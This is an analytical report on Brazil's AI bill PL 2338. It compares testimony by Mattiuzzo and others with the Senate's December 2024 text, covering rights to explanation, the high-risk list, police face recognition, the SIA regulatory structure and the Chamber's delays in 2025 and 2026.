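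Rodrigues and Mattiuzzo described different problems with the use of face recognition on Black people. Mattiuzzo pointed to unrepresentative training data, which developers could improve. Rodrigues objected that Brazilian policing and criminal justice are themselves racist. Better data would not solve that, because police could use an accurate system to watch Black neighbourhoods more closely than white ones. Rodrigues's argument therefore supports a ban even if the technology improves, while Mattiuzzo's on its own does not.

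On innovation, however, Mattiuzzo was closer to Rodrigues than to Rollo. Rodrigues had called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. In her closing remarks, Mattiuzzo said that Ibrac took regulation's effect on innovation seriously, but that it was simplistic to treat the two as completely incompatible. She gave the example of seat belts, which restrict car designers and cost manufacturers money, but which people now accept as sensible.

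Rollo had used the example of a knife, saying that nobody holds the manufacturer responsible when someone stabs a person in the street. With seat belts, by contrast, the law requires the manufacturer to build in protection before anyone gets hurt. But a seat belt is an easy case, because it is a single part and engineers can measure how well it works in a crash test. The benefit of explaining a shoe recommendation is much harder to measure, and Mattiuzzo did not say how the senators should weigh it against the cost.

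## The text the Senate passed, compared with her points

The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 gives a right to an explanation only to people affected by high-risk systems. This meets much of the complaint Mattiuzzo made for Ibrac in 2023, that the bill gave people the same rights at every level of risk. A search found no statement by her on the 2024 drafts, so the comparison is this report's own. She also did not speak at the CTIA's September 2024 hearing on self-regulation and good practice, a subject she had discussed with the jurists in 2022.

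### Two tiers of rights

Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, rewrote the jurists' draft several times between April and December 2024. The full Senate then adjusted the wording of only one article, according to the Senado Federal's legislative record, so the committee's version of 5 December is in substance the one now before the Chamber. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) describe that version in detail in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. They wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, which had contributed to the jurists' draft and was campaigning for the bill. By their account, the version clearly separates rights that everyone has from rights that depend on the system.

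| Right | Bill of May 2023 | Text of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To know about the AI system | Every system | Every system, except those used only for cybersecurity and cyber defence |
| To privacy and data protection | Every system | Every system |
| Not to suffer unlawful discrimination | Every system | Every system |
| To an explanation | Every system, within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases | High-risk systems, within a reasonable time |
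| To contest a result | Any system, if the effect was serious | High-risk systems |
| To human review | Any system, if the effect was serious | High-risk systems, depending on context, risk and the state of the technology |

The Senate's text would greatly reduce the work for the shop with five million customers. The shop would have to tell them that an AI system was involved, but it would not have to explain to 5,000 of them why they had seen a particular pair of shoes. Mattiuzzo had asked only for guidance on adapting the rights, but the senators removed three of those rights entirely for low-risk systems.

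The Senate added some flexibility for high-risk systems. The authorities will set deadlines for companies to explain a result, based on how complex the system is and how many companies are involved. Trade secrets can limit what a company has to disclose. Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted to go further by making all the rights that apply to high-risk systems subject to tests such as reasonableness, technical feasibility and usefulness. Gomes rejected this in his written opinion of 3 December, *Complementação de Voto*, because he thought the existing conditions were balanced.

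It is unclear whether Ibrac influenced the new structure. Gomes attributed changes in the article on high-risk rights to amendments by Senators Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira. Many business groups wanted lighter duties, and Ibrac's request may have been one of several similar ones.

The change disadvantages people who are treated badly by a supposedly low-risk system. Suppose a car rental company's software turns away customers whose phone numbers end in 7, and nobody has classified the software as high-risk. Under the original bill, a customer could have asked why. The Senate text still protects her against unlawful discrimination but gives her no way to find out why she was turned away. Mattiuzzo justified the new rights partly by the danger of spurious correlations, which can occur in any system. The Senate text therefore fits her complaint about uniform rights better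 than it fits this justification for the rights themselves.

Other law fills part of the gap, as FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, points out in *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), its guide to the bill for companies. Article 20 of the LGPD already lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests, if those decisions were based solely on automated processing of personal data. But if a clerk at the rental company approves each refusal, the company can argue that the article doesn't apply. FIEMG acknowledges that systems outside the high-risk category can also affect people significantly, but accepts the restriction because human review of every automated decision would be expensive.

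The Senate's text also defines indirect discrimination more narrowly. A neutral rule that disadvantages a group now counts only if the rule is itself abusive or unlawful. In the original bill, the disadvantage was enough unless the rule had a reasonable and legitimate justification. Residents of the refused district would probably find the new version harder to use.

### What counts as high-risk

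In the 2023 bill, the high-risk label mainly determined what companies had to do. It now also determines whether a person can demand an explanation, so the list of high-risk uses matters more than it did when Mattiuzzo testified.

At the October 2023 hearing, the law scholars Ana Carla Bliacheriene and Leonardo Parentoni objected that risk depends on how a system is applied, not on the sector that uses it. A hospital, for example, might have one program that reads scans and another that orders bed linen, and only the first is likely to hurt a patient. The original list was open to this objection because one entry covered "applications in the area of health". Mattiuzzo took no position on the list at that hearing.

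The Senate text meets much of the objection. It still lists fields such as health, education and employment, but most entries now describe a use, and many add a condition. Software for medical diagnosis is high-risk if it poses significant risks to physical or mental health. Software for judges is high-risk if it helps them establish facts or apply the law, but not if it handles administrative work. The Brazilian program that Adriana Rollo defended in 2023, which reads breast cancer patients' reports, would no longer be high-risk simply because it is used in health care, and a regulator would have to consider what happens to a patient when the program misreads her report.

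The new wording also leaves out phones that recognise their owner's face, because the biometric entry now covers systems that recognise emotions and excludes those that only confirm a particular person's identity.

The 2023 bill listed the assessment of people's credit rating and capacity for debt as high-risk. Zanatta and Rielli list 12 high-risk uses in the later text, and credit rating is not among them. This is the most important change for Mattiuzzo's own subject, since credit scoring is the main example in her article with Mendes. A borrower who is refused a loan and wants to contest the score may now have to argue that a loan is an essential private service, because systems that control access to such services are on the list. If that argument fails, the borrower can rely only on the LGPD and the general ban on discrimination.

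The list has the opposite effect for workers. Two senators proposed guaranteeing human review of automated decisions to punish or dismiss employees. One of them, Humberto Costa, told the committee that people who work through apps were already losing their accounts without knowing why. Gomes rejected the proposal. In November, he had already removed rules on mass layoffs at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. But the bill classifies systems that decide on dismissals or control access to self-employment as high-risk, so many of these workers would have the right to human review anyway.

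The original bill allowed police to use continuous remote identification, such as face recognition, in public places only once Congress had passed a separate law. The Senate text bans real-time identification but makes its own exceptions, including investigations authorised by a judge, searches for missing people, and the execution of arrest warrants, so police would apparently no longer have to wait for the separate law. Data Privacy Brasil opposed this throughout 2024. The ban on assessing people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes, however, is closer to what Fernanda Rodrigues requested in 2023.

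### Late changes to the list

Gomes kept the list open, so regulators can add new uses without going back to Congress. He gave two reasons in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the committee's final vote. A closed list would soon be out of date, and it would give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally dangerous uses were not on it. The second reason is a competition argument that might appeal to Ibrac. In return, he strengthened regulators' duty to give reasons when they add a use.

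Gomes removed internet applications from the high-risk list in the last week, after three senators asked him to and he agreed that the entry was too generic. On 3 December he still defended a related provision, which let regulators consider a threat to democracy or to the integrity of information when adding new uses to the list. He noted that the United Nations and the G20 had used the concept of information integrity. Two days later he removed this provision too, citing freedom of expression, and accepted a new article that reserves the regulation of online content for a separate law. Supporters of the provision said it concerned the reliability of what AI systems produce, not what people post.

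Gomes also turned the preliminary risk assessment, which the original bill had required for every system, into a recommended practice, a less conspicuous change that may matter more for people's rights. Generative AI is an exception, according to a summary for deputies, Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. A system can legally be high-risk even if its provider has never checked, but customers are unlikely to know that, and the provider has little reason to seek a classification that adds to its duties and its customers' rights. The change is somewhat at odds with Mattiuzzo's advice in 2022 to start from at least a rough assessment of risk. High-risk systems must still undergo a full impact assessment, which is the sort of threshold she had suggested, but that requirement is harder to enforce if nobody has done the preliminary assessment.

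### From one authority to a system of regulators

The 2023 bill required the executive to designate one authority as the central body for applying the law. According to AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an English translation of the original, this authority would have had to coordinate with existing regulators but could have enforced the law itself. The data protection authority, the ANPD, put itself forward in its *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, arguing that its role in protecting privacy and personal data makes it a key authority for AI and that the bill overlaps with the LGPD in many places.

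During 2024 the senators replaced the central authority with the SIA, a national system that joins the ANPD to the regulators of sectors such as telecommunications, health, aviation and banking. Businesses in several industries had pressed for these regulators to have a bigger role because they did not want a new agency to hold too much power. The system also includes CRIA, a council for cooperation between regulators, and CECIA, a committee of experts and scientists.

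The law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma describes the ANPD's three jobs in a legal opinion, *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (Palma, 2025). The ANPD coordinates the system, issues general rules, and regulates activities that have no regulator of their own. The health regulator would deal with diagnostic software and the central bank with a bank's fraud detection. The ANPD would regulate a program that screens job applications, since that has no obvious sectoral regulator. Two senators tried to delete this residual role as an undue concentration of power. Gomes kept it but stated more clearly that it applies only where no sectoral authority exists.

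The argument for sectoral supervision is that existing regulators know their sectors. A health regulator already knows how to judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe, and a bank would prefer not to explain its business to a second agency. In slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the AI researcher Dora Kaufman adds that the ANPD specialises in personal data, which most AI applications do not use. She proposes that ministries, once they have trained staff, regulate the sectors that have no regulator. The SIA would then harmonise the rules and share good practice.

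Her observation about personal data weakens the case for the ANPD less than it seems to, because the uses most likely to harm individuals, such as hiring and awarding benefits, nearly always involve such data. A central authority can also prevent gaps and contradictions. Without one, if a company sells the same face recognition program to banks, airports and schools, three regulators could require three different impact assessments. The Senate's compromise lets the ANPD set a common procedure and leaves the details to each sector, although it may be hard to tell in advance which rules are general and which are details.

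Mattiuzzo's testimony doesn't favour either model, since her call in 2022 for effective enforcement left room for one body or several.

CADE, where she used to work, is not a typical sectoral authority because it regulates competition in every industry. Zanatta and Rielli say one purpose of the SIA is to work with regulators of such cross-cutting subjects, which would naturally include CADE. Its powers became more specific only in a later bill from the executive.

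### The executive's bill and the wait in the Chamber

President Lula's government sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA on 8 December 2025, almost a year after the Senate vote. Under the Constitution, only the president may introduce bills that create federal administrative bodies, which is probably why the government did not rely on PL 2338, a senator's bill. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), a request for a legal study by the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, includes the text of the government's bill.

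The government's bill would put a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence above the ANPD. The council would consist of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD, by then a regulatory agency, and would approve strategic guidelines that the regulators have to implement. The ministers could easily outnumber the ANPD, so the government would have considerable influence over how regulators apply the law. The council would also oversee both AI regulation and industrial policy, which is relevant to Mattiuzzo's call for a strategy, although creating it would not in itself provide one.

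Several other provisions relate to points she had raised. The ANPD would issue general guidelines on how people exercise their rights, and regulators could create simplified regimes with lighter obligations. Anyone with a reasoned request could ask a regulator to assess how risky a system is, so the rental company's customer could at least challenge the system's classification if she suspected a problem. CRIA would become an advisory committee with members from business, civil society and the people affected by AI. Gomes had refused to give business confederations seats in the SIA because he saw the SIA as a way of coordinating public bodies.

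Members of the SIA would have to tell CADE immediately about anything they found during inspections that might be relevant to competition law. CADE would also gain the power to order developers of high-risk systems to give it access to the data they had used for training, validation and testing, provided it had concrete evidence of an infringement. This could help it investigate, for instance, whether competing shops had trained their pricing software on each other's confidential sales figures. But pricing software is not on the Senate's list of high-risk systems, so a regulator would have to add it before CADE could use this power.

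The Chamber's special committee had meanwhile been studying PL 2338 itself, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). Motta also wanted an agreement first with the Senate, which will have to consider any changes (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

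In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes a regulatory vacuum for companies, which still had to comply immediately with the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign. It is unclear whether the deputies have returned to the bill since the elections.
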